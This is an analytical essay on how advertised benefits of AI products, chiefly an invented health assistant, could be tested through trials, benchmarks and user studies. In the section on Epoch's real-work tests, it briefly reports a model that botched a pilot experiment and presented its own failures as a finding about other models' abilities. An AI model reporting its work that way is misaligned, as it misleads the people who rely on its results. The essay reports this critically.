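The European Union leaves the burden of proof to national law. But its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 requires member states to let courts or regulators demand evidence for a factual claim when the circumstances justify it. They can then treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader provides too little evidence or none. The directive has no general rule that the evidence must be older than the claim. Depending on national law, a company might therefore find it easier to defend its January advertisements with a good trial from June in the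 EU than in Britain or the United States.

### Do trials cost too much?

Critics say the American standard suppresses true claims. In *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Abbott (2014) argues that randomised trials are too expensive and often impractical for food. Abbott predicts that companies that cannot afford to prove a health benefit will stop mentioning it and compete on packaging and image instead.

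Abbott's main example is Kellogg, which began advertising in 1984 that its All-Bran cereal might reduce the risk of some cancers. The evidence was mostly observational, but the FTC defended the campaign. Other cereal makers began to advertise their fibre content. Claims about diet and heart disease rose from under 2% of advertising to over 8% by 1989, and Americans' fat consumption fell faster after 1985. Abbott credits this new advertising with improving diets. That is possible, but the evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and people may have had other reasons to eat less fat in those years.

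The example is better as an argument about risk. If Kellogg had been wrong, its customers would have eaten some bran for nothing. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) describes the FTC's traditional approach as weighing the harm of allowing false claims against the harm of banning true ones. Under that approach, a low-risk claim can go ahead on weaker evidence, which would help "drafts email faster" as it helped All-Bran. The claim about the health assistant would need stronger evidence, because people could come to serious harm if it were false.

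POM Wonderful, the juice company in the 2015 case, shows how weaker evidence can mislead. It advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque on the basis of a study of 19 patients, ten of whom drank the juice. Two larger randomised trials, of 73 and 289 people, then found no significant difference from a placebo. POM funded research on its products, spending more than $35 million by 2010, and knew these results. It kept advertising the 30% figure into 2009 without mentioning either trial.

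The FTC ordered POM to have at least two randomised trials before claiming that its products treat or prevent any disease. The appeals court upheld the requirement for one trial but struck down the blanket requirement for two. Judge Srinivasan reasoned that one excellent trial supported by other good evidence might convince every expert in the field, and that banning the claim in that case would deprive people of useful information. His reasoning accepted part of the objection Abbott had made three months earlier.

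When POM objected to the cost of trials, the court replied that POM needed them because of the claims it had chosen to make. A company that cannot afford a trial can still advertise what its evidence does show, if it discloses the limits effectively. Saying that the evidence is inconclusive might be enough, but calling the research "promising" or "preliminary" would not be, because readers take such words as praise.

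The objection is stronger against the 2022 guidance, which covers more claims than the court considered. POM had claimed to treat or prevent specific diseases, and the FTC expressly left open what more general health claims would need. The law firm Keller and Heckman objects, in *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*, that the guidance calls for randomised trials whether a product claims to "support heart health" or to "treat chronic heart failure". The health assistant falls somewhere between these. Its makers do not claim that it treats anything, so they could argue that the POM decision does not apply to them. But they do claim that it changes what people decide, and a randomised trial is the most reliable way to test that.

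An AI company can run a trial more easily than a juice company in some ways, because it can give participants the product over the internet and record their decisions on test cases the same day. But an assistant, unlike juice, may change several times before its makers have published a trial. The guidance tells advertisers to compare the product they sell with the one in the study, but its examples concern doses and recipes. To make that comparison for an assistant, a company might have to repeat at least part of the trial after each major update, which would make the objection about cost more serious.

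The company could also take the court's advice and claim less. It might say: "In 500 written cases, our assistant recommended the same level of care as a panel of doctors 90% of the time. We have not tested whether it helps people decide." This is a less attractive advertisement, but the company could support it without running a trial.

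## Writing a benefit claim as a test it can fail

If the company wants to keep its original line, "Our assistant helps older adults decide when to see a doctor," it will have to run a trial. It first needs to restate the line as a hypothesis that the trial results could contradict. The current wording does not specify the outcome, comparator or population, so it fits almost any result.

### Filling in what the advertisement leaves out

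Drug researchers have a similar problem with the claim that a medicine "works". The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) advises them to define the effect they are looking for before they design the trial. They have to settle who the patients are, what the alternative treatment is, what to measure, and how to handle patients who stop taking the drug. A test of an AI product also needs to specify a version and a date. A benefit claim needs a margin, which is the smallest benefit that would make the claim true as buyers understand it.

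For the health assistant, the company could choose the following:

| Element | Choice for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults aged 65 and over who live at home in the United States and own a smartphone, including those who seldom use it |
| Deployed system and date | Version 3.1 on the free plan, with default settings, as sold on 1 March |
| Comparator | Whatever people already use, such as a search engine, a relative, a nurse line or another chatbot |
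| Outcome | Whether the person chooses the right level of care in a written case |
| Time horizon | Eight weeks after the person gets the assistant |
| Margin | 2 percentage points |
| Failure | Any result that does not show a benefit above 2 points |

The advertisement's claim then becomes a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong: "Giving these adults version 3.1 raises the share who choose the right level of care eight weeks later by more than two percentage points, compared with leaving them to their usual sources."

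The outcome measure comes from the closest real trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which people read written cases and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had revised each case until they agreed on the best answer. The researchers counted how often people chose too little care separately from how often they chose too much, because the consequences differ. The invented company should do the same, so that a fall in needless trips cannot hide a rise in missed emergencies.

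The comparator takes more thought, because many older adults may already use some other AI product. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had tested how AI affects people's performance. Some of their trials allowed the comparator group only an internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. Banning chatbots in the comparator group would show what AI adds, but a buyer who already has a chatbot wants to know what this assistant adds. A ban is also hard to enforce. One researcher noted that patients in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. A comparator of "usual sources" includes other chatbots and excludes only the advertised assistant.

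The version matters because a company can change a model halfway through a trial. Another researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a model start to refuse more requests after an update and could not return to the earlier version. The invented company controls its own product, so it can keep version 3.1 running for everyone in the trial, and it should then sell that version.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking whether the finished result fits into one sentence that names the population, the AI access they had, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparator and the period, and says where more evidence is needed. If the result doesn't fit, it is usually overstated.

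### Margins and verdicts

The company has an incentive to choose a small margin, because a benefit of more than half a point is easier to show than a benefit of more than two points. So it should ask older adults and doctors how much improvement would make the assistant worth using, and publish their answers with the result.

The margin differs from the benefit the company expects, which it needs to plan the trial's size. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for medical researchers, recommends planning around a difference that is realistic or that matters to the people concerned. Here the company expects right decisions to rise by six percentage points, from 44% to 50%.

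Any trial leaves some uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true benefits that fit the data reasonably well. The claim passes only if the whole interval is above the margin. With about 2,430 people in each arm (the product group and the comparator group), the interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the observed benefit:

| Observed benefit | 95% interval | Verdict |
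|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 3.2 to 8.8 | The trial supports the claim |
| 4 points | 1.2 to 6.8 | There is probably some benefit, but it may be below the margin |
| −1.5 points | −4.3 to 1.3 | The trial contradicts the claim |

The company cannot advertise the benefit after the second or third result. A larger trial might settle the question after the second, but after the third the company should change the product.

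*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that tested whether AI assistance for clinicians reduced treatment failures within 14 days. The interval for the effect ran from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit, but it did not rule out a substantial one.

### Three readings of a population claim

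A company that says its product serves a population well could mean at least three things. To separate them, divide the population into groups. For any group $g$, the benefit is the average outcome with the product minus the average outcome with the comparator:

$B_g = P_g - C_g$

For the health assistant, $P_g$ and $C_g$ are percentages of right decisions. If $m$ is the margin and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, the three readings are:

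| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| The average benefit is large enough | $w_1B_1 + w_2B_2 + \dots > m$ |
| Every group's benefit is large enough | $B_g > m$ for every group |
| The product harms no group | $B_g \ge 0$ for every group |

Here is an invented set of true results for four groups, each a quarter of the population:

| Group | Comparator | Product | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 74, uses a smartphone daily | 48% | 62% | +14 |
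| 65 to 74, seldom uses one | 44% | 49% | +5 |
| 75 and over, uses a smartphone daily | 45% | 53% | +8 |
| 75 and over, seldom uses one | 39% | 36% | −3 |
| Everyone | 44% | 50% | +6 |

The average benefit of six points is well above the margin, so the claim passes on the first reading. It fails on the other two because people in the last group decide worse with the assistant. Perhaps they leave out symptoms when they type and trust the reply instead of phoning a daughter. If that group had gained one point instead of losing three, the product would have harmed no group, but the claim would still fail on the second reading.

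Even on the third reading, a benefit claim can be true while the assistant harms some people. A group gains five points whether five people in every hundred decide better and none decide worse, or fifteen decide better and ten decide worse. The trial can't distinguish these cases because each person takes part either with the assistant or without it, not both.

The right reading depends on what the advertisement conveys. "AI-powered assistance for every student", if it promises a benefit at all, suggests the second reading. The health assistant's line does not say "every", so the average could be a fair test of it. But a company that knew a quarter of its audience did worse could still mislead them by leaving that out. The FTC gives the example of a supplement that relieves tiredness in people who lack a certain mineral. Fewer than 2% of the advertisement's target audience lack it, so the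 advertiser should make clear that only people with the deficiency are likely to benefit.

### How many people the test needs

Small trials miss real benefits. The chance that a trial detects a benefit of a given size is its power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. They also commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people in each arm is approximately:

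$n = 7.84 \times [p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)] / d^2$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected shares of right decisions in the two arms, and $d$ is the gap between the expected benefit and the benefit the trial has to rule out. The 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% risk and 0.84 to the conventional 80% power.

The 44% starting point is realistic, since participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the right level of care 43% of the time overall. With 44% and 50%, the part in square brackets is 0.4964. To show only that the benefit is above zero, the company needs about 1,080 people per arm, because $d$ is 0.06. To show that the benefit is above the two-point margin, it needs about 2,430 per arm, or 4,860 in all, because $d$ is then the six-point benefit minus the margin, or 0.04.

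Most trials of this kind are much smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two arms, could reliably detect a rise from 44% only if the rise was at least about 25 percentage points. A company that finds no benefit in such a small trial has therefore learned very little about whether there is a six-point benefit.

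*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter standard for new claims about AI, a 0.5% risk of a false finding instead of 5%. The health assistant's trial would then need about 4,130 people per arm. That is a lot for a young company to recruit, but the stricter standard may be justified when thousands of people could act on the claim.

The second reading of a population claim requires even more participants. Suppose all four groups really gain six points, and the company recruits 2,430 people per arm in each group, giving each an 80% chance of passing. If the groups' results are independent, the chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a true claim would fail more often than not. The company would need about 3,940 people per arm in each group, or about 31,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of passing in all four.

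Reporting that no group did significantly worse proves little if the trial tested only the average, although such a trial would be much cheaper. With 100 people from a group in each arm, the margin of error on that group's benefit is about plus or minus 14 points, so the trial would almost certainly miss the three-point loss among people over 75 who seldom use a smartphone.

### Fixing the plan in advance

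Preregistration means publishing a trial's plan, including its hypothesis and analysis, before collecting data, so that outsiders can check whether the researchers followed it. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that many journals require it for field experiments but machine-learning conferences do not.

Another of the FTC's examples shows what can happen without a fixed plan. A juice seller pays for a good study of 100 people, which finds no significant benefit. The seller then changes the outcome being measured, runs a weaker study of 50 people, and advertises the favourable result. A public register would at least have shown the earlier study.

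An AI company could also keep the outcome and change the product. If version 3.1 fails, it can adjust the hidden instructions and test version 3.2, then 3.3, until one passes. Suppose none of the changes makes any difference and the true benefit is exactly two points, so the claim is barely false. Each trial has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten trials passes is about 22%.

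Improving a product after a bad result is still a good idea, so a plan has to allow for it. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which tests a system for writing personalised content, limited the number of changes that could be made and kept every failed attempt on record. It also ruled out using the same test data both to tune a later version and to confirm that it worked. The health company could likewise use its first trial to improve the assistant, but it would need new participants for the next one and would have to report both trials.

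Researchers can change a registered plan for good reasons if they disclose the change. Bean and colleagues had planned for exactly 300 participants in each group, with two cases each. After technical faults forced them to replace some participants, they instead collected 600 responses per group, with no more than two from any one person. They reported the change, so readers can judge it for themselves, and it looks harmless.

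### Counting everyone in the product group

Some people in the product group will never open the assistant. The FTC advises counting them anyway, which can change the result considerably.

Suppose the assistant is useless. Half the population is confident about health matters and decides correctly 55% of the time, while the other half does so 33% of the time, which makes 44% overall. If only the confident half of the product group opens the assistant, its users score 55%. The comparator group scores 44%, so the useless assistant appears to add 11 points. Analysis by assignment avoids this error by comparing everyone offered the assistant with everyone not offered it. Both groups then score 44%.

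This method understates the effect of using the product because it measures the effect of offering it. The FDA accepts that the effect of an offer is not always the most useful figure. If half the group uses the assistant and the average gain across the group is six points, the company can divide six by one half to estimate a gain of 12 points among users. This estimate is valid only if the offer had no effect on the people who ignored it and nobody in the comparator group used the assistant. The company should publish the six-point figure as well.

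People who leave the trial are a different problem from people who stop using the product. The company can and should still give a written case to someone who has deleted the app, but it has no result for someone who no longer answers. Bean and colleagues excluded 101 people who dropped out after starting the main part of their study. They found no evidence that dropping out was linked to people's group, which makes a serious distortion less likely. If far more people had left one group than the other, the comparison would have been much weaker.

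### When a result should lapse

A successful trial shows what version 3.1 did for the people who took part, over eight weeks. The company should decide beforehand which changes to the product would mean it can no longer rely on that result. These should include a new underlying model, new hidden instructions about health and a different way of asking for symptoms, but probably not a new colour scheme.

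The company may argue that the old result still holds because its new model is better. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would make better decisions.

Repeating the original trial with the new version, at 2,430 people per arm, would usually be cheaper than showing that the new version is about as good as the old one. If both versions lead to right decisions 50% of the time, a trial would need about 9,800 people per arm to show that the new one is no more than two percentage points worse.

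A result can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that repeating a study six months later would give a different picture, because people would have become more familiar with AI. If free chatbots improved and the comparator group's score rose from 44% to 49%, an assistant that still produced 50% would have a benefit of one point, below the margin. The claim should therefore have an expiry date as well as a list of changes that cancel it. Twelve months might be reasonable for a health assistant, though nobody has shown the right period.

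### Benefits that are hard to measure

Some companies will object that a table can't capture their product's real benefits. The health company might say that its assistant helps older adults understand their health better and gives them more control over their own lives. Counting right decisions would miss much of this, because a woman may understand her illness well and still decide, for good reasons of her own, not to see a doctor.

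The objection is partly right, but both words imply results that a trial can check. Someone who understands her symptoms should be able to say what might be causing them. Bean and colleagues tested this by asking participants to name the medical conditions behind their choice. A harder test would give people a new case a week later, without the assistant. An assistant that improves people's decisions while they use it could still fail this test if they had learned to rely on it instead of learning about their health.

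To test a claim about autonomy, the company could first ask people what matters most to them, such as avoiding hospital or staying mobile. It could then check whether their later choices match those priorities more often with the assistant than without it. It could also measure how often people drop a well-informed preference because the assistant pushed them to, and whether they feel in control.

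These tests don't address which of these things autonomy is. Some people would say that a man who gladly hands every decision to the assistant has used his autonomy, and others would say he has given it up. A trial can measure how much the assistant changes his independence and his risk of a missed stroke, but he has to decide whether more independence is worth a higher risk.

The company should therefore say which consequences it means and test for them. For example, the claim "People who used our assistant could explain their symptoms better a week later" could fail a test. If the company cannot name any result that would count against "more autonomy", it should not advertise that benefit as a fact about its users.

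## Benchmarks and simulated users

A trial with thousands of participants takes months, but a company usually has benchmark scores when it launches a model and may advertise them as benefits to users. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra (2026), OpenAI promises "significant efficiency gains in real knowledge-work tasks". The evidence is a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

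These figures support a claim that Astra is faster and better than Sol at those tasks. Concluding that an office worker would save any time requires several further assumptions.

### From a score to a benefit

Suppose the company behind the invented health assistant finds that its model picks the right level of care in 90% of written cases. To get from there to "helps older adults decide when to see a doctor", it has to assume four things:

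| Assumption | How it could fail for the health assistant |
|---|---|
| The questions resemble users' questions | The cases describe one clear illness, while many older adults have several at once |
| Users supply what the question supplies | The case lists every symptom, while a real user leaves out the important one |
| The scoring matches the benefit | The model gets a point for the right answer even if the user wouldn't understand it or act on it |
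| The company sells the configuration it tested | The test used a slower, more expensive setting than the free plan |

Astra's score depends on similar assumptions. OpenAI's comparison includes only the model's minutes, so it leaves out any time the worker spends checking and repairing the model's work.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well benchmark makers check such assumptions. Andrew Bean, who led the review, also led the medical study that supplied the invented trial's outcome measure. A language model helped screen 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

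Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% included artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. Most papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Two companies could therefore both advertise a "harmless" model and mean different things.

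For 12% of the benchmarks, the makers took all their questions from data that was easy to get. The reviewers illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a one-point lead over a rival is more than luck. About 53% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

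Some of these judgements were subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample contains only conference papers up to 2024, so it may not represent the tests that companies now build for their own launches.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, one of those company tests, comes much closer to real use than an exam does. Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. OpenAI produced them partly with language models and partly by having people try to expose models' weaknesses. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply.

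A group of 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, and the overall score is the average across conversations.

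Here is an invented example, in which a man of 79 writes that his right hand has gone numb:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Names stroke as a possible cause | 7 | No | Yes |
| Asks when the numbness began | 5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 25 possible | 13/25 = 52% | 15/25 = 60% |

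Reply B scores higher, but reply A contains the advice he most needs. Real doctors might give the advice about the ambulance more weight. OpenAI reports results for emergencies separately, which would help expose a model that kept writing replies like B, but a buyer who saw only the overall score would miss the problem.

A high score would support the substantial advertising claim that, in written health conversations, the model's replies met most of the criteria that doctors set. OpenAI found that the grading model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, and it published the conversations and criteria, so outsiders can repeat the test.

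Like other tests on written cases, HealthBench leaves out the person who describes the symptoms and acts on the reply. It also has no comparison group, so a high score does not show that users make better decisions. When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. That 28-point gap measures a difference in the quality of replies and can't be converted into a number of people who would have gone to hospital in time.

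### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Even a simple-sounding score can be easy to misread. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health and law. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how they tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and give it no access to search. They then calculate a hallucination rate:

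$\text{hallucination rate} = \text{wrong} / (\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{unanswered})$

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, which may be a small or large share of all the questions. In this invented example, three models have the same rate and give no partly correct answers:

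| Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The rate can rise even as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If its successor gets 80 right and 14 wrong, and declines 6, the rate is 70% (14 of 20), although users see fewer wrong answers.

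An advertisement that said "half the hallucination rate of our rival" could therefore be accurate and still mislead, because many readers would take it to mean half as many wrong answers. To work out the share of wrong answers, they would also need the accuracy figure. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so they gave wrong answers to about 49% and 39% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to only about 22%.

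None of these figures predicts how often a model is wrong about everyday matters, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that only an expert could answer.

A low hallucination rate isn't a benefit in itself either. Jackson and colleagues also calculate an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and they acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 on it. A health assistant that always replied "I don't know, ask your doctor" would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't help users decide when to see a doctor.

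### Right once and right every time

Accuracy is usually an average over single attempts, but users may ask the same thing repeatedly and in different words. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how much this matters with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

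The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They had an estimated 86% chance, on average, of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

Occasional errors sharply lower the score on the stricter measure. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three. The family's score is the product of the four questions' chances, so unreliable answers to one question lower the whole score.

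Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly 95.6% of the time on a single try, and on all four tries at the same question 93.8% of the time. Its score fell to 80.5% over whole families of related questions. A company that checked its health assistant by repeating identical questions could therefore miss a serious weakness, since the assistant might recognise "my left arm feels heavy" every time but miss "I keep dropping things with my left hand".

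Models with similar average accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure of consistency.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these percentages aren't general error rates. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which would matter less for a health assistant that handles only text. The four people who tried each original question were right 91% of the time, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try.

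Kelly and colleagues tested the models without the hidden instructions and tools that a consumer product adds. Wang and colleagues compared the API with the chat products and found that the products were less accurate and less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the products.

Wang and colleagues also found that large differences between models were much more likely to carry over to the products than small ones. On a general-knowledge test where all seven models scored between about 92% and 96%, their API ranking was almost unrelated to their product ranking (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings). On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. A buyer can reasonably expect a 30-point lead to hold in the product, but a two-point lead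 may disappear or reverse.

### When people have to ask the question

The tests above give the model a complete question, whereas *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people ask it themselves. The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and gave them to online participants. Participants had to chat with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, before choosing an answer, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. They also answered some questions alone, and the researchers tested each model alone on the same questions.

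The main study had 650 participants. Benchmarks are usually scored by having the model reply with a single letter, and the resulting accuracy differed from that of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. With free answers, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models were tested without users. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o were 9 points more accurate than those with Llama. A company that advertised the 25-point lead would therefore have greatly exaggerated the advantage to users.

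Only 34% of conversations matched the assumptions behind a benchmark, with the user copying the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. The researchers closely examined conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of these. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked something slightly different or left out a necessary detail.

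People also corrected the models' mistakes. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions. The models helped people too. When participants tried a question before using the chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. The benchmark was therefore poor at predicting the size of this benefit.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at noticing that a detail is missing. Exam questions may also understate the problem for health, because a participant could copy the whole question from the screen, while an older adult with a new pain has no text to copy.

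### Simulated users

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the people with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person in a test conversation. Chang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o by giving it a question and telling it to act as a human who wanted the answer. They also trained a second version on real conversations from their study. Both versions then faced questions that had played no part in this training, and the researchers compared the results with those of real people:

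| Method of predicting people's accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

The untrained simulated user was no better overall than leaving the user out. It greatly overestimated how well people would do because it didn't make their mistakes. In the Oxford medical study, simulated patients also failed to predict the difficulties real participants had.

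Training helped, but an average error of 15 to 17 points per question is still large beside the health assistant's two-point margin. Some of that error is noise, since only a few people answered each question. Random errors would partly cancel out over many questions, but a tendency to overestimate people would not. The training requires conversations with real people, so a health company would have to recruit older adults anyway, then check the simulation against others whose conversations it had not used for training.

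Simulated users are more useful for finding faults. The company could run 10,000 conversations in which a simulated man complains about his back and mentions his numb hand only in the third message. If the assistant ignores the hand, the company has found a fault worth fixing, even if it doesn't know how many real men would talk that way. But the company could not use these conversations to advertise that the assistant helps older adults make better decisions.

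### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and no model met the standard for an employee on any task.

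An overall index can hide differences between tasks because it averages strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

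Real work also includes decisions that benchmark designers usually make in advance. In an earlier round of Epoch's test, which had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this error and adds that many benchmarks contain only easily graded tasks and that developers sometimes train models for the test.

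A score of 65% on Epoch's tasks means the work met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work. It doesn't measure how much of the employee's time the model saved. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

Eleven tasks at one research group are a narrow sample, and the 17-point gap might shrink or reverse in a law office. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do lowers the scores, so the scores understate how much the models can help with Epoch's work as a whole.

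### What benchmarks can prove

Benchmarks remain useful to both companies and their critics because they are cheap and repeatable. Kelly and colleagues, for example, collected 58,752 answers from 18 models. The health company could run its 500 written cases overnight after every update and would quickly see if a new version had started to miss a warning sign. By contrast, it would have to recruit 4,860 people each time it repeated its trial.

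Benchmarks can also cover emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to study in other ways. Very few participants in an eight-week field trial would have a stroke. A tester can instead write 200 stroke cases, describe each in several ways, and find out which descriptions the assistant misses, all without putting anyone at risk.

A benchmark can refute a capability claim outright. Suppose the company advertises that its assistant chooses the right level of care in 90% of written cases, and an outsider tests it on 500 new cases of the same kind. If the assistant gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The cases need to be new because a developer may have trained its model on published ones. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason.

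A poor benchmark score is evidence against a benefit claim but doesn't disprove it, because people sometimes catch a model's mistakes. But if the assistant missed half of all strokes even when the case listed every symptom, the company would need strong evidence from real users before claiming that the assistant helps them decide. If the assistant passed, the company would have a good reason to pay for a study with older adults.

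## Controlled studies of people using AI

Unlike a benchmark, a controlled user study includes people using the product. Participants choose what to ask, interpret the reply and decide what to do, while a comparison group makes the same decisions without the product. The Oxford medical trial, from which the company took its outcome measure, is the closest such study for the invented health claim.

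### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each scenario described someone's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, along with details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then chose one of five levels of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

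Three randomly assigned groups had help from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The fourth group, the controls, could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

The researchers compared each choice of care with the level that three doctors had agreed on. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and a participant needed to name only one of them. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between:

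| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of controls did. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

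The models themselves were less accurate at choosing the level of care. Llama 3 chose correctly only 48.8% of the time when given the whole scenario, so a person who copied its answer would have been wrong about half the time. GPT-4o, the best of the three, chose correctly 64.7% of the time.

In an online summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that we are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions but not for deciding where to seek care, where the trial found no clear difference in either direction. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is five to six points, so the trial could have missed a benefit or harm as large as the invented company's two-point margin.

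### Where the information was lost

The conversations show that the models' knowledge failed to reach people at two points. The researchers checked how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
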